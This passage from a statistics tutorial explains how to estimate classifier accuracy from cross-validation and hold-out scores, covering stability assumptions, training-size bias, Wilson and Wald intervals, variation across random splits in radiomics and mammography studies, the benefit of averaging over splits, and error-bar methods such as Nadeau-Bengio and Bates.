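With the correction, the limit in the example is about 13%, even for an algorithm that never makes an error. For unbounded losses, such as squared error, the limit is α.

The exponent N/n is roughly the number of separate datasets of size n that the available data could supply. Luo and Barber show that a simple test comes close to the best possible. It divides the data into separate batches of n + 1 cases, trains the algorithm on n cases from each batch, tests it on the remaining one, and counts the errors. For n = 160, a perfect algorithm would have an 80% chance of passing a test against guessing at the 5% significance level with four batches, and would always pass with five, which need 805 cases.

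This is compatible with the finding of Bates and colleagues that cross-validation estimates the expected error more accurately than the refitted model's error, because the settings differ. They studied one well-behaved method and had no cases left to test its final model. Luo and Barber keep test cases for the fitted model and require a guarantee that holds for every possible algorithm. The 15.0% is still a reasonable estimate of μ_160, but any statement about its accuracy depends on assumptions about the training procedure. Few people would worry about a hidden flaw like the twin's in a familiar method such as logistic regression.

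### What stability can rescue

The usual assumption is algorithmic stability, which means a small change in the training data has little effect on the result. Luo and Barber measure it by removing one training case and recording how much the loss on a new case changes, on average. When the loss is classification error, this average, β, is the share of new cases whose prediction changes from right to wrong or the reverse.

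If an algorithm is stable enough, a hold-out score for one fitted model can also serve as an estimate of the algorithm's average error. For an algorithm without internal randomness, the average gap between R(f) and μ_n is at most 2nβ, so the fitted models all have nearly the same error when β is far below 1/n. This condition is demanding. With n = 160, the bound guarantees an average gap of at most two percentage points only if removing a training case changes at most one in 16,000 new predictions.

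Weaker stability does not help with this kind of guarantee. If the assumption allows β to be as large as 2/n, or 1.25% of new cases in the example, Luo and Barber obtain the same limit on black-box tests as with no stability assumption. They add that even fairly simple algorithms are often too variable to meet the strong condition. Analysts also cannot easily check the condition from data, because black-box tests of stability face similar limits, as Kim and Barber showed in 2023. They therefore have to justify assuming stability through mathematical analysis of the method, which exists for nearest-neighbour prediction and ridge regression, among others.

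### Training on 160 cases instead of 200

The cross-validation average estimates μ_160, but a model refitted on all the data is trained on 200 cases. More training data usually improves a model, so the average tends to overstate the refitted model's error and understate its accuracy.

For least squares with Gaussian features, Bates and colleagues give an exact formula for the expected error, σ²(1 + p / (n − p − 1)), where σ² is the noise variance. With σ² = 1, it gives these values:

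| Number of features | Expected error, 160 cases | Expected error, 200 cases | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 1.14 | 1.11 | 2.9% |
| 100 | 2.69 | 2.01 | 34% |

The bias is therefore small when the model has plenty of data for its complexity, and large when extra cases would still improve it a lot. The simulations show the same pattern for classification. In the logistic regression with 100 cases, the true error of the full-data model averaged 28.7%. Ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on 90 cases, gave 30.4%, and the single split with 80 training cases gave 33.3%. With a weaker signal, the three figures were much closer, at 39.1%, 39.6% and 40.1%. For telling corn from oats in real radar data with 100 cases, cross-validation gave 9.7% against a true error of 9.5%.

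An analyst can estimate the bias by also training on fewer cases. Bates and colleagues expect error to fall roughly as a + b/n, for constants a and b. Under this rule, accuracy improves three-fifths as much from 160 to 200 cases as from 120 to 160. If leaving out two folds at a time instead of one lowered the accuracy from 85.0% to 83.0%, the model refitted on 200 cases would have an expected accuracy of about 86.2%. This 1.2-point correction may not be worth making, because the difference between the two averages is noisy. For comparison, an accuracy of 85% on 200 independent cases has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

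The bias can also affect a comparison of two methods. It cancels out if both would gain equally from the extra 40 cases. If one would gain more, cross-validation underestimates its refitted performance by a larger amount, and a close ranking could change after refitting.

Using more folds reduces the bias because each model trains on more cases, 190 with 20 folds and 199 with leave-one-out. According to O'Connell and Speiser, the main part of the variance of the cross-validation average does not depend on the number of folds, so using more folds need not make the average less precise. However, Nachum and colleagues find that fewer folds work better for a rule that ignores the features and always predicts the most common class in its training data. With exactly 100 cases of each class, leaving one case out makes its class the smaller one, so the rule predicts the other class and is wrong every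 time. Leave-one-out therefore estimates the rule's accuracy as 0%, although its true accuracy is 50%.

Training size cannot explain the gap between the two scores in the example, because all five fold models trained on 160 cases.

### The model behind the 92.5%

The 92.5% estimates the performance of f_5, the model that the analysts trained on folds 1 to 4 and tested on fold 5. It is direct evidence about that model only, but the cross-validation average can help improve the estimate because the five models came from the same procedure and share most of their training data. If the analysts use f_5, the 92.5% is a relevant but imprecise score. If they chose fold 5 because its score was high, the 92.5% is too high on average.

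If the analysts refit on all 200 cases, the 85.0% is the better guide to the final model's accuracy, with a small upward adjustment for the extra training data. Most analysts who refit discard f_5 along with the other four models, so the published "test accuracy" is often the accuracy of a discarded model.

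## How much the score on one fold varies

The 92.5% comes from 40 cases, and a different 40 would probably have given a different score. For n independent cases and a true accuracy p, this sampling noise gives the score a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

or about 5.6 percentage points for a fold of 40 at a true accuracy of 85%. The five fold scores in the example have the same standard deviation. Sampling noise is therefore enough to explain the differences between them, though five scores are too few to rule out other causes.

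If the true accuracy is 85%, any given fold has a 13% chance of reaching 37 or more correct predictions by luck, and the chance is higher for the best of five folds. Adding test cases reduces the noise only slowly. Halving it to 2.8 points takes 160 test cases instead of 40.

### An interval for 37 out of 40

Analysts usually express this noise as a 95% confidence interval. Intervals computed this way should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, and the percentage that actually do is the method's coverage.

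The textbook method, the Wald interval, is the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, with the standard deviation estimated from the observed accuracy. For 37 out of 40 correct, the interval runs from 84.3% to 100.7%, although accuracy cannot exceed 100%. When a model gets every case right, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 95% gets all 40 cases right about 13% of the time, and the interval then excludes the true value.

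The Wilson interval avoids both problems by calculating the standard deviation at each candidate value instead. It contains every true accuracy p for which the observed accuracy p̂ lies within z = 1.96 standard deviations of p:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p) / n

Solving this for p gives the two ends of the interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 37 out of 40, the interval runs from 80.1% to 97.4%. At a true accuracy of 80.1%, the standard deviation is 6.3 points, so a score of 92.5% is 1.96 standard deviations above the true accuracy. At 97.4%, the standard deviation is 2.5 points, and 92.5% is 1.96 standard deviations below. The middle of the interval is 88.8%, close to what the analysts would get by adding two right and two wrong answers to the data. The interval includes the cross-validation average of 85.0%, so the score on fold 5 is compatible with that average.

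Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, compared interval methods in simulations with 10 to 250 test cases. With fewer than 50 cases and a high true score, the Wald interval often had coverage below 90%, and sometimes 60% or less. The simplest bootstrap interval, which resamples the test cases and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores, was also unreliable. The Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals did much better.

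Anglin also calculated how many test cases a given precision requires. If the true accuracy is 85%, it takes 51 cases for a 95% Agresti-Coull interval to be within 10 percentage points either side, and 199 cases to be within 5. A fold of 40 is too small for either, and 199 cases would be nearly the whole dataset in the example.

Evaluations of language models have the same problem, because expert-written test questions are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, list benchmarks with as few as 15 mathematics problems or 75 machine learning competitions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the usual justification for the Wald interval.) They simulated test sets for models whose true accuracies were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

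Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a prior that makes all accuracies equally likely. The choice hardly matters in the example, where the Bayesian interval runs from 80.1% to 97.3%.

All these calculations assume independent cases. If a fold contains several cases from each person, and the model tends to get a person's cases all right or all wrong, the fold holds less information than the same number of independent cases would. Anglin corrects for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of cases per person and ρ is the correlation between results for the same person. Suppose the 40 cases are images of both eyes of 20 patients, with ρ = 0.5. The fold then holds as much information as about 27 independent cases, and the standard deviation of its score rises from 5.6 to 6.9 points.

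The interval also applies only to f_5. As an estimate of μ_160, the expected performance of the training procedure, the score has a second source of variation, because some training sets produce better models than others. The two variances add, so if the true accuracies of models trained on 160 cases had a standard deviation of 3 points, the total standard deviation would be √(5.6² + 3²), or about 6.4 points.

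### A thousand splits of the same patients

Researchers can see this variation directly by splitting one dataset many times. An, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Radiomics machine learning study with a small sample size*, did this with brain scans. Radiomics describes a medical image with many numbers, such as measures of a tumour's shape and texture. The easier task was to distinguish glioblastomas from brain metastases in 167 patients, and the harder one was to distinguish low-grade from high-grade meningiomas in 258 patients.

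For each task, they made 1,000 random splits, with 70% of the patients for training and 30% for testing, and kept the class proportions the same in both parts. In each split, they tuned a LASSO model by five-fold cross-validation within the training part, then scored it on the test part. LASSO is a form of regression that drops most of its inputs. They repeated the procedure with a random half of each dataset.

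The test AUC for meningioma grade averaged 0.799 over the 1,000 splits, with a standard deviation of 0.045. With half the patients, the average fell to 0.697 and the standard deviation rose to 0.073. Three of the splits of the full meningioma data show how far apart the two scores can be:

| Split | Cross-validation AUC, training part | Test AUC | 95% interval for the test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
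| No. 346 | 0.882 | 0.667 | 0.539–0.796 |
| No. 602 | 0.709 | 0.911 | 0.847–0.976 |
| No. 106 | 0.830 | 0.821 | 0.724–0.919 |

Using the same patients and the same method, a team that drew split 346 would probably report a model that overfits, while a team that drew split 602 would report one that does surprisingly well on new patients. The test intervals for the two splits do not overlap, and neither includes the overall average of 0.799.

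The first two splits are not typical, because An and colleagues chose them for their large gaps. The two test AUCs are 2.9 standard deviations below the mean and 2.5 above it, and a few results that extreme are expected among 1,000 splits. Most of the variation looks like ordinary sampling noise. The interval for split 106 implies a standard error of about 0.050 for a test set of about 77 patients, close to the 0.045 observed across splits. The observed figure should be slightly lower, because every test set comes from the same 258 patients, which leaves out the variation that would come from collecting different patients.

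### Why the two scores move in opposite directions

In splits 346 and 602, one score is high and the other low. This is partly because easy cases that land in the test part raise the score there and are missing from the rest of the data, which lowers the score on the rest.

In the simplest version, each case has a fixed chance of a correct prediction, whichever split the analysts use, so the average over the whole pool is fixed too. If a test part containing a share t of the cases is easier than the pool by d, the remaining cases must be harder than the pool by td/(1 − t). In the example, t is one-fifth and fold 5 scores 7.5 points above the overall 85.0%, so the other four folds together score 1.9 points below it.

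For a 70:30 split, the score on the training part deviates by three-sevenths as much as the score on the test part, in the opposite direction, so the gap between the two scores should be about 10/7 times the deviation of the test score. An and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of this gap, which allows a rough check. The square root of the sum of the squares of those two figures gives the gap's typical size.

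| Task | Standard deviation of test AUC | Predicted typical gap | Observed typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma or metastasis | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
| The same, half the patients | 0.072 | 0.103 | 0.101 |
| Meningioma grade | 0.045 | 0.064 | 0.068 |
| The same, half the patients | 0.073 | 0.104 | 0.116 |

The agreement is good for such a simple model, especially since the AUC depends on pairs of cases and tuning raises some of the cross-validation scores. If the training and test parts were independent samples, the predicted gaps would be about a sixth smaller and would fit less well, though the difference is slight in the first row.

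Training can add to the effect, because the model has few unusual high-grade tumours to learn from if most of them land in the test part. An and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that uses only two features, tumour sphericity and flatness. In one split, the boundary that separates the training patients well puts many test patients on the wrong side.

They also tried other validation methods on the ten splits in which the cross-validation AUC exceeded the test AUC by the most. The median gap was 0.184 with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, 0.187 with ten repetitions, 0.166 with nested cross-validation and 0.134 with the bootstrap. They conclude that none of the methods corrected the gap sufficiently. But they had picked these splits for their unlucky test sets, and no method that uses only the training patients can detect that.

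So a hold-out score well below the cross-validation average is only weak evidence of overfitting, and one well above it is only weak evidence that the model generalizes.

### Mammograms from 700 women

Hou, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Classification performance bias between training and test sets*, began with a result from an earlier study that had made them suspicious: their models had done better on the test set than in cross-validation. The task was to predict from mammograms which women with ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early breast cancer, would turn out at surgery to have invasive cancer. Of the 700 women, 114 had it.

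In one study, researchers repeatedly shuffled the data and split it into 400 women for training and 300 for testing (40 times according to the abstract, 50 according to the methods). For a logistic regression on radiomic features, the cross-validation AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.70 and the test AUC from 0.59 to 0.73. When the cross-validation AUC was higher, the test AUC tended to be lower. Across four sets of input features, one score accounted for 74% to 80% of the variance in the other.

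The fixed-difficulty model also predicts this. With 300 test and 400 training cases, the cross-validation score should move three-quarters as much as the test score. The test AUCs of the four models vary by 0.11 to 0.16, so the cross-validation AUCs should vary by 0.08 to 0.12. They actually vary by 0.09 to 0.13.

The trade-off disappeared when Hou and colleagues replaced logistic regression with a support vector machine, a more flexible classifier. Its scores varied at least as widely, with test AUCs from 0.50 to 0.72 for the radiomic features, but the training and test scores had no clear relation. A likely reason is that its predictions for a given woman changed more from one training set to the next, so the difficulty of the cases affected the scores less.

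The best set of features also varied with the split, and the one that did best in the earlier study was no longer the best. Random imbalances in age or lesion size did not explain the pattern. Few splits had significant differences in either, and leaving those splits out did not change the result.

Hou and colleagues also ran cross-validation on increasingly large random groups of women and found that the median AUC stabilized only when the groups had more than 500 women. This may understate the number needed, because all the groups came from the same 700 women and the results had to converge as the groups approached that size.

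### What averaging gains

Averaging several scores reduces the noise, but by less than it would if they were independent. If k scores each have variance σ² and any two have correlation r, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k, which equals

σ²(r + (1 − r)/k)

As k grows, the part that depends on k shrinks toward zero, leaving rσ², which further splits of the same data cannot remove.

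The Nadeau-Bengio approximation, which sets r equal to the share of cases used for testing, holds if the result for each case does not depend on which cases trained the model. Under the same assumption, folds that share no test cases are uncorrelated. With 200 cases and an accuracy of 85%, this gives:

| Scores averaged | Variance relative to one fold | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|
| One fold of 40 | 1 | 5.65 |
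| 5 random splits with 40 test cases each | 0.36 | 3.39 |
| 20 random splits | 0.24 | 2.77 |
| 200 random splits | 0.204 | 2.55 |
| 5 folds that cover all 200 cases | 0.20 | 2.52 |

Five folds do slightly better than 200 random splits because they test every case exactly once. Five random splits leave about a third of the cases untested and test some of the others several times.

Less noise also makes it easier to detect that a model works at all. Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues (2009), in *Factors Influencing the Statistical Power of Complex Data Analysis Protocols*, reanalysed seven datasets for predicting cancer outcomes from gene activity. An earlier analysis, which used hold-out scores from many random splits, had found a statistically significant signal in only two of them. Using ten-fold cross-validation repeated 100 times, they found a significant signal in six.

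However, they also changed the score, the classifier, the balance of the classes and the significance test. In their simulations, the earlier method detected a real signal at most 30% of the time. Switching to the AUC and a better classifier raised this to 75%, and adding repeated cross-validation and balanced classes raised it to 93%. Repeated cross-validation can therefore account for at most the last 18 points of the improvement.

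### Sample gain

Eve and colleagues measure the benefit of averaging over splits by its "sample gain", the factor by which a single test set would have to grow to give a score as precise as the average. If 20 splits with 40 test cases each have a sample gain of 4, their average score is as precise as the score from one split with 160 test cases.

Measuring the gain requires the true performance of each fitted model, so the researchers used simulated data and large public datasets. They repeatedly drew a small study set, split it at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and scored every fitted model on a very large separate set as well. The difference between a model's two scores is its evaluation noise. In the main simulation, a regression task with 1,000 training cases, the gains were:

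| Algorithm | Gain after 20 splits | Gain after 200 splits |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Extremely randomized trees | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Small neural network | 6.8 | 10 |
| Regression on random features | 8.6 | 15 |

The gains for ridge regression almost exactly match the 4.2 and 4.9 that the variance formula predicts with r = 0.2. The fitted models are so similar that when one predicts a case badly, they all do, so testing that case again adds little.

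The other two algorithms at the bottom of the table, the neural network and the random-feature regression, exceed 5 even though the dataset is only five times the size of a test set. This can happen because both start from new random numbers in every fit. One fit may predict a case badly while another predicts it well, so testing the same case again with a new fit averages out some of the random variation between fits.

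The gains reached about 11 after 20 splits in experiments on real data, which covered image classifiers for cancer in tissue samples and language models that predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. In simulations with only 5 to 100 labelled cases, the gains were lower, but going from 5 to 20 splits still multiplied them by 1.1 to 2.0.

Sample gain covers only the uncertainty in the average score as an estimate of R̄, the average true performance of the models fitted in the run. It leaves out the difference between R̄ and the expected performance of the procedure, which can be large. Eve and colleagues report that subtracting each model's true performance typically reduces the covariance between splits by a factor of ten to a thousand. A gain of 15 therefore does not make a study 15 times as informative about the algorithm.

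### When to stop splitting

Analysts do not have a huge extra test set, so they cannot measure the gain themselves. Eve and colleagues offer a substitute, which they call the redundancy, ω. It takes the cases that two splits both tested, calculates the correlation between the two models' errors on them, and multiplies it by the share of data used for testing. The approximate gain from k splits is then

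k / (1 + (k − 1)ω)

If the test set is one-fifth of the data and the errors are perfectly correlated, ω is 0.2 and the gain after 20 splits is 4.2. If the correlation is 0.25 instead, ω is 0.05 and the gain is 10.3.

Three splits are enough for a first estimate of redundancy. In a preregistered test on 243 simulated set-ups, no run in the top third for redundancy after three splits reached a gain of 10 after 20 splits, so high redundancy is a good reason to stop. Low redundancy is less informative. It makes further splits worth trying, but only about a third of the runs in the bottom third reached a gain of even 7. The method needs a separate error for each case, so it works for accuracy but not for the AUC.

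### Retraining on one fixed split

Many deep learning studies keep one split and train the network several times with different random seeds. Averaging these runs reduces the noise from the seeds but not the noise from the choice of test cases. Eve and colleagues separate the evaluation noise into a part A₁, shared by all models trained and tested on that split, and a part A₂, which differs from one training run to the next. The variance of an average over k runs is

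A₁ + A₂/k

If half the variance is shared between runs, averaging 20 runs reduces the variance by a factor of only 1.9, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than a factor of 2. Repeating the run doesn't help at all if the algorithm has no random elements, because every run returns the same model. In the example, retraining on folds 1 to 4 with 20 seeds would still test every model on the same 40 cases, and if those cases are easy, all 20 scores will tend to be high.

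### Why folds beat random splits

O'Connell and Speiser explain the advantage of folds by dividing the variance of a cross-validation average into two parts. Sampling variance comes from which cases the study collected. Split noise comes from how the analysts assigned those cases to training and testing, and would disappear if they averaged over every possible assignment.

K-fold cross-validation gives all cases equal weight in both testing and training, which removes the main part of the split noise. Random splits give some cases more weight than others. For a fixed predictor and a test share q, S random splits multiply the variance by

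1 + (1 − q)/(qS)

Five splits with a test share of one-fifth give a factor of 1.8, exactly the ratio of 0.36 to 0.20 in the earlier table.

The AUC is an exception to this result because ordinary k-fold cross-validation compares a positive case with a negative one only when they share a fold. The shuffle that assigns cases to folds determines which pairs are compared, and this adds noise that grows with the number of folds. In the simulations, the AUC varied less with five folds than with ten. One remedy is to split the positive and negative cases separately into k folds, then hold out each combination of one positive and one negative fold in turn. This covers every pair but takes k² training runs.

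These results leave little reason to repeat k-fold cross-validation, but Eve and colleagues recommend splitting repeatedly and report that repeated five-fold cross-validation gives similar gains to random splits. The two papers agree that one pass through the folds achieves nearly all the possible gain for stable methods such as ridge regression, but they make different assumptions about less stable methods. O'Connell and Speiser conclude that k-fold cross-validation is close to optimal on the assumption that most of the variance comes from the separate effects of individual cases rather than from particular combinations of cases. They also hold an algorithm's random seeds fixed or average over them. Their theory also predicts that repetition will help when combinations matter a lot.

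They also count more as variance, because they measure the distance to the procedure's expected performance and so include the differences between training sets, which sample gain leaves out. In one of their simulations, scored by the squared error of predicted probabilities, training effects made up 45% of the main part of the variance. The 2.52 points in the table above exclude these effects. An analyst with only one run must estimate them indirectly, which is a problem for the error bars.

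### Cases where averaging helps least

Nachum and colleagues look for worst cases rather than typical ones. One is the rule that always predicts the most common label in its training data. Leave-one-out cross-validation can estimate this rule's accuracy as 0%. The same problem occurs in a milder form with larger folds. If the labels are coin flips, the rule's true accuracy is always 50%. But when the labels in the dataset are nearly tied, the fold scores can all be too low, and averaging them cannot correct an error they share.

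With 200 cases, their formula gives the five-fold average a typical error of about 5.0 points. The typical error is 7.9 points for a single fold of 40 cases and 3.5 points for 200 fresh test cases. Using ten folds instead of five raises the average's typical error to about 5.5 points. The squared error is roughly proportional to √k/n, where k is the number of folds and n is the number of cases.

Every algorithm that minimizes its training error has at least one population on which cross-validation performs this badly, because such an algorithm must predict the most common label when all cases have identical features.

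Nachum and colleagues constructed an even worse example, a rule that counts the 1s in its training data and switches its prediction back and forth as the count rises. The covariance between two fold scores is then about 0.042/m for large folds of m cases, however many other cases the models share in training. The variance of one fold score is 0.25/m, so the correlation is about 0.17. Averaging five folds reduces the variance to about a third of that of one fold, whereas averaging five independent scores would reduce it to a fifth. Averaging more folds of the same size cannot reduce it below about a sixth of the variance of one fold.

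The paper describes this as no better than a single hold-out fold, up to a constant factor. That constant matters in practice, because even in this case averaging can reduce the variance by as much as a factor of six.

Both rules break O'Connell and Speiser's condition about combinations of cases, so neither result contradicts theirs. With coin-flip labels, knowing one label barely helps predict whether the model will get it right. All the variance comes from how the labels combine, and the number of folds can then matter a lot. Useful models trained on data with a real signal are rarely so sensitive to a near tie, so these results are better read as limits on what can be guaranteed than as predictions for a typical study.

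### Ranking two algorithms

Averaging can also change which of two algorithms ranks higher. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict Yelp ratings from 3,000 reviews and repeated the comparison 50 times. BERT had a slightly higher mean accuracy on a large separate test set. It ranked first in 24% of the runs with a single split, in at most 18% with a single split and a larger test set, and in 56% with an average over 20 splits.

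More test data did not help because the problem was in training. XLM-RoBERTa usually scored higher than BERT, but in some runs it failed to learn and scored so low that its mean fell below BERT's. Such runs are likely to appear among 20 splits but not in a single one. Even so, 56% is not much better than chance, so 20 splits were too few to establish the order reliably.

Which model is better depends on how people will use it. Someone who trains once and has to accept the result should care about the mean, which favours BERT. Someone who can spot a failed run and start again may prefer XLM-RoBERTa, because the usual result of a single split is more relevant to them.

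## Error bars for the cross-validation average

Many papers follow a cross-validation average with a plus-or-minus figure, as in "85.0 ± 5.6", without saying what the second number is. The five fold scores in the example are 77.5%, 85.0%, 82.5%, 87.5% and 92.5%. An author could report any of these figures for them:

| Figure after 85.0 | What it is |
|---|---|
| ± 5.6 | Standard deviation of the fold scores |
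| ± 5.0 | The same, with the squared deviations divided by 5 instead of 4, as some software does by default |
| ± 2.5 | Standard error: the standard deviation divided by √5 |
| ± 4.9 | Half-width of a 95% interval based on that standard error |
| Usually smaller | Standard deviation of the averages from several runs with different shuffles |

The 5.6 describes how much a score on 40 cases varies from fold to fold, and the average of all five folds is more precise than a single score. A reader who mistook the 5.6 for a standard error would put the accuracy between 74% and 96%, or between 79.4% and 90.6% if they mistook it for the half-width of an interval.

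The last row is the most misleading because it measures only the variation caused by how the cases are split into folds. A very stable model could give almost the same average after every shuffle, even with only 50 cases.

### What the spread of fold scores leaves out

The standard error of 2.5 points is calculated as if the five scores were independent, but they are not. Any two of the five models share 120 of their 160 training cases, and the cases in each fold help train the models tested on the other folds.

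Bates and colleagues explain the consequences with a decomposition by Bengio and Grandvalet (2004). Let e_i be the error on case i, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Three numbers are enough to describe how these errors vary together:

- a₁ is the variance of the error on a single case.
- a₂ is the covariance between the errors on two cases in the same fold.
- a₃ is the covariance between the errors on two cases in different folds.

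With n cases in k folds of m cases each, the variance of the cross-validation average is

a₁/n + a₂(m − 1)/n + a₃(n − m)/n

In the example this is a₁/200 + 39a₂/200 + 160a₃/200. Even a tiny a₃ matters, because the formula divides a₁ by 200 but multiplies a₃ by 0.8. At an accuracy of 85%, a₁ is 0.1275 and contributes 0.00064. If a₃, the covariance between folds, were only 0.0004, it would contribute 0.00032, half as much as a₁.

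The usual standard error misses a₃ entirely. Let v be the variance of one fold score and s the standard deviation computed from the k scores. Anything that moves all the scores together cancels out of the differences between them, so s² is on average v − a₃. The estimated variance of the average, s²/k, is therefore (v − a₃)/k on average, while the true variance is

v/k + a₃(k − 1)/k = (v − a₃)/k + a₃

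The estimate is too small by exactly a₃. If a₃ is 0.0004, or two percentage points squared, a standard error of 2.5 points should be √(2.5² + 2²), or about 3.2.

If the 200 cases happen to be unusually good training material, all five models do better than usual, and the average overestimates μ_160, the expected accuracy with 160 training cases. The spread of the five scores does not reflect this error.

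### Why one run is not enough

Bengio and Grandvalet also proved that no formula can fix this for every model and population using the errors from a single run. The target is a sum of variances and covariances, so the natural estimator is a weighted sum of the squares e_i² and the products e_i e_j. If μ is the expected error, these terms have simple averages:

- a₁ + μ² for the square of one error
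- a₂ + μ² for a product of two errors in the same fold
- a₃ + μ² for a product of two errors in different folds

Let A, B and C be the total weights on the three kinds of term. The estimator's average is then

A·a₁ + B·a₂ + C·a₃ + (A + B + C)μ²

To match the true variance, A must be 1/n, B must be (m − 1)/n and C must be (n − m)/n. These add up to 1, which leaves an unwanted μ². Removing it would require the weights to add up to 0, so no choice works. Adding terms of other orders does not help, because their averages involve features of the error distribution that the true variance does not contain.

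The theorem rules out only estimators that are right on average in every situation. Analysts can still make assumptions about the model, accept error bars that tend to be too wide, or train the model more times.

### Four intervals from the same five scores

The simplest intervals use only the standard deviation across the folds, s = 5.59 points, and the number of folds. The multiplier is 1.96 from the normal distribution or 2.776 from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom.

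| Method | Half-width | In the example | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive z | 1.96 s/√k | ± 4.9 | 80.1–89.9% |
| Naive t | 2.776 s/√k | ± 6.9 | 78.1–91.9% |
| Nadeau-Bengio with t | 2.776 s√(1/k + n_test/n_train) | ± 10.4 | 74.6–95.4% |
| Undivided standard deviation | 1.96 s | ± 11.0 | 74.0–96.0% |

The t interval allows for the imprecision of s, which is estimated from only five scores. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, an s of 5.6 would be compatible with a true standard deviation from 3.3 to 16.1 points, and naive z intervals would contain the true mean only 88% of the time. The t interval corrects the low coverage but still leaves out a₃.

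Nadeau and Bengio's correction (2003) allows for correlation between the scores. If any two scores have correlation r, s² is on average the variance of one score times 1 − r. Substituting this into the formula for the variance of an average of correlated scores gives

s²(1/k + r/(1 − r))

With r equal to the test share, as in their approximation, the second term becomes n_test/n_train. In the example this is 40/160, which raises the standard error from 2.5 to 3.75 points.

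They derived this correction for repeated random splits, and the same reasoning applied to folds would give no correction. For folds, the correction is better seen as a safety margin, which is large enough if the true correlation is no higher than 0.2. The correlation was about 0.17 in the worst case that Nachum and colleagues constructed.

The correction is not always right for random splits either. O'Connell and Speiser show that in large samples it is exact when analysts fit the model by minimizing the same loss they report, such as a logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood and scored by log-loss. For other combinations, such as a logistic regression scored by accuracy, the correction can be too large or too small.

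Using the undivided interval means treating the average as no more precise than one fold. The interval's width would be about right if the correlation between folds were 0.44, but it also depends heavily on the number of folds. With ten folds of 20 cases, sampling noise alone would give the fold scores a standard deviation of about 8.0 points, and the interval would widen to ± 15.6, even though the average would be about as precise as before. The Nadeau-Bengio interval with t would be ± 8.3, so the two methods give similar results for five folds but not for ten.

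### How the Bates interval works

Bates and colleagues simulated data with 90 cases and 1,000 features, only four of which affected the label, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that removes most features. The usual 90% intervals from ten-fold cross-validation missed the true error 31% of the time, instead of the intended 10%. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

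Their remedy is to measure how far cross-validation averages tend to be from the truth, by running cross-validation many times on parts of the data and checking each result against cases it did not use. For five folds, the steps are:

1. Set one fold aside and run four-fold cross-validation on the other four. Record the average error, E_in.
2. Train a model on all four of those folds and test it on the fold set aside. Record its average error, E_out.
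3. Calculate the squared difference, (E_in − E_out)².
4. Estimate the sampling noise in E_out as the variance of the individual errors in the fold, divided by the number of cases in it.
5. Do the same with each of the other folds set aside, then reshuffle the data and start again. Bates and colleagues use 200 shuffles.
6. Subtract the average of step 4 from the average of step 3.

The subtraction is needed because E_in and E_out differ for two reasons. E_in is an imperfect estimate of the model's true error, and E_out contains noise from the 40 cases in the fold. Let R be the true error of the model trained in step 2. Then

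E[(E_in − R)²] = E[(E_in − E_out)²] − E[(E_out − R)²]

This holds because E_out equals R on average for any given training set, and the cases used to calculate it are independent of everything used to calculate E_in. Steps 3 and 4 give unbiased estimates of the two terms on the right. Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem does not rule this out, because the method uses many more model fits than a single run of cross-validation.

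The result applies to cross-validation on four-fifths of the data, so Bates and colleagues multiply it by (k − 1)/k to adjust it to the full dataset. They also keep its square root between the standard error for n independent cases and √k times that value. In the example, these limits put the half-width of a 95% interval between roughly 5.0 and 11.1 points, before a transformation that Bates and colleagues apply to classification errors.

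The interval also includes the correction for training size, because its inner models train on only three folds (120 cases). It is therefore centred on the estimated accuracy when training on all 200 cases, not on the 85.0%.

The Bates interval is designed to cover the error of the model refitted on all the data, even though cross-validation estimates the expected error of the procedure more accurately. Bates and colleagues chose this target because they could estimate the squared distance to it and knew of no similar way to do so for the expected error. In their simulations, the interval covered both errors at similar rates.

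### How well it does, and what it costs

The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals missed the refitted model's error in several of their experiments. A perfect method would score 10%.

| Data | Naive interval | Bates interval | Width of Bates interval relative to naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 100 cases, 20 features | 14% | 5% | 1.47 |
| Simulated, 90 cases, 1,000 features | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
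| Simulated, 200 cases, 1,000 features | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Crop radar, 50 cases | 14% | 8% | 1.21 |
| Crop radar, 100 cases | 12% | 9% | 1.52 |
| Community crime rates, 50 cases | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |

The Bates interval's miss rate is closer to 10% in most rows, but the interval is too wide in the first row and still misses too often in the last. The naive interval improves as the number of cases grows relative to the number of features. For least squares with 20 features, it had poor coverage until there were about 400 cases.

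Sun and Tibshirani (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for the Cox Model Test Error from Cross-Validation*, extended the method to survival models, which predict how long patients will live or remain free of disease. They scored these models by the concordance index, which resembles the AUC and is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher predicted risk has the event sooner. This score is not an average over single cases, so for step 4 they used a different variance estimate, the jackknife, which measures how much each case affects the score.

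In a simulation with 100 cases and 150 features, naive 90% intervals missed the concordance index 36% of the time and Bates intervals 13%. For 929 patients in a colon cancer trial, the miss rates were 17% and 10%. For gene activity data, with 150 patients at a time and 180 genes, they were 21% and 11%. An analyst who reports the AUC could adapt the method in the same way, using a standard formula for its variance in step 4.

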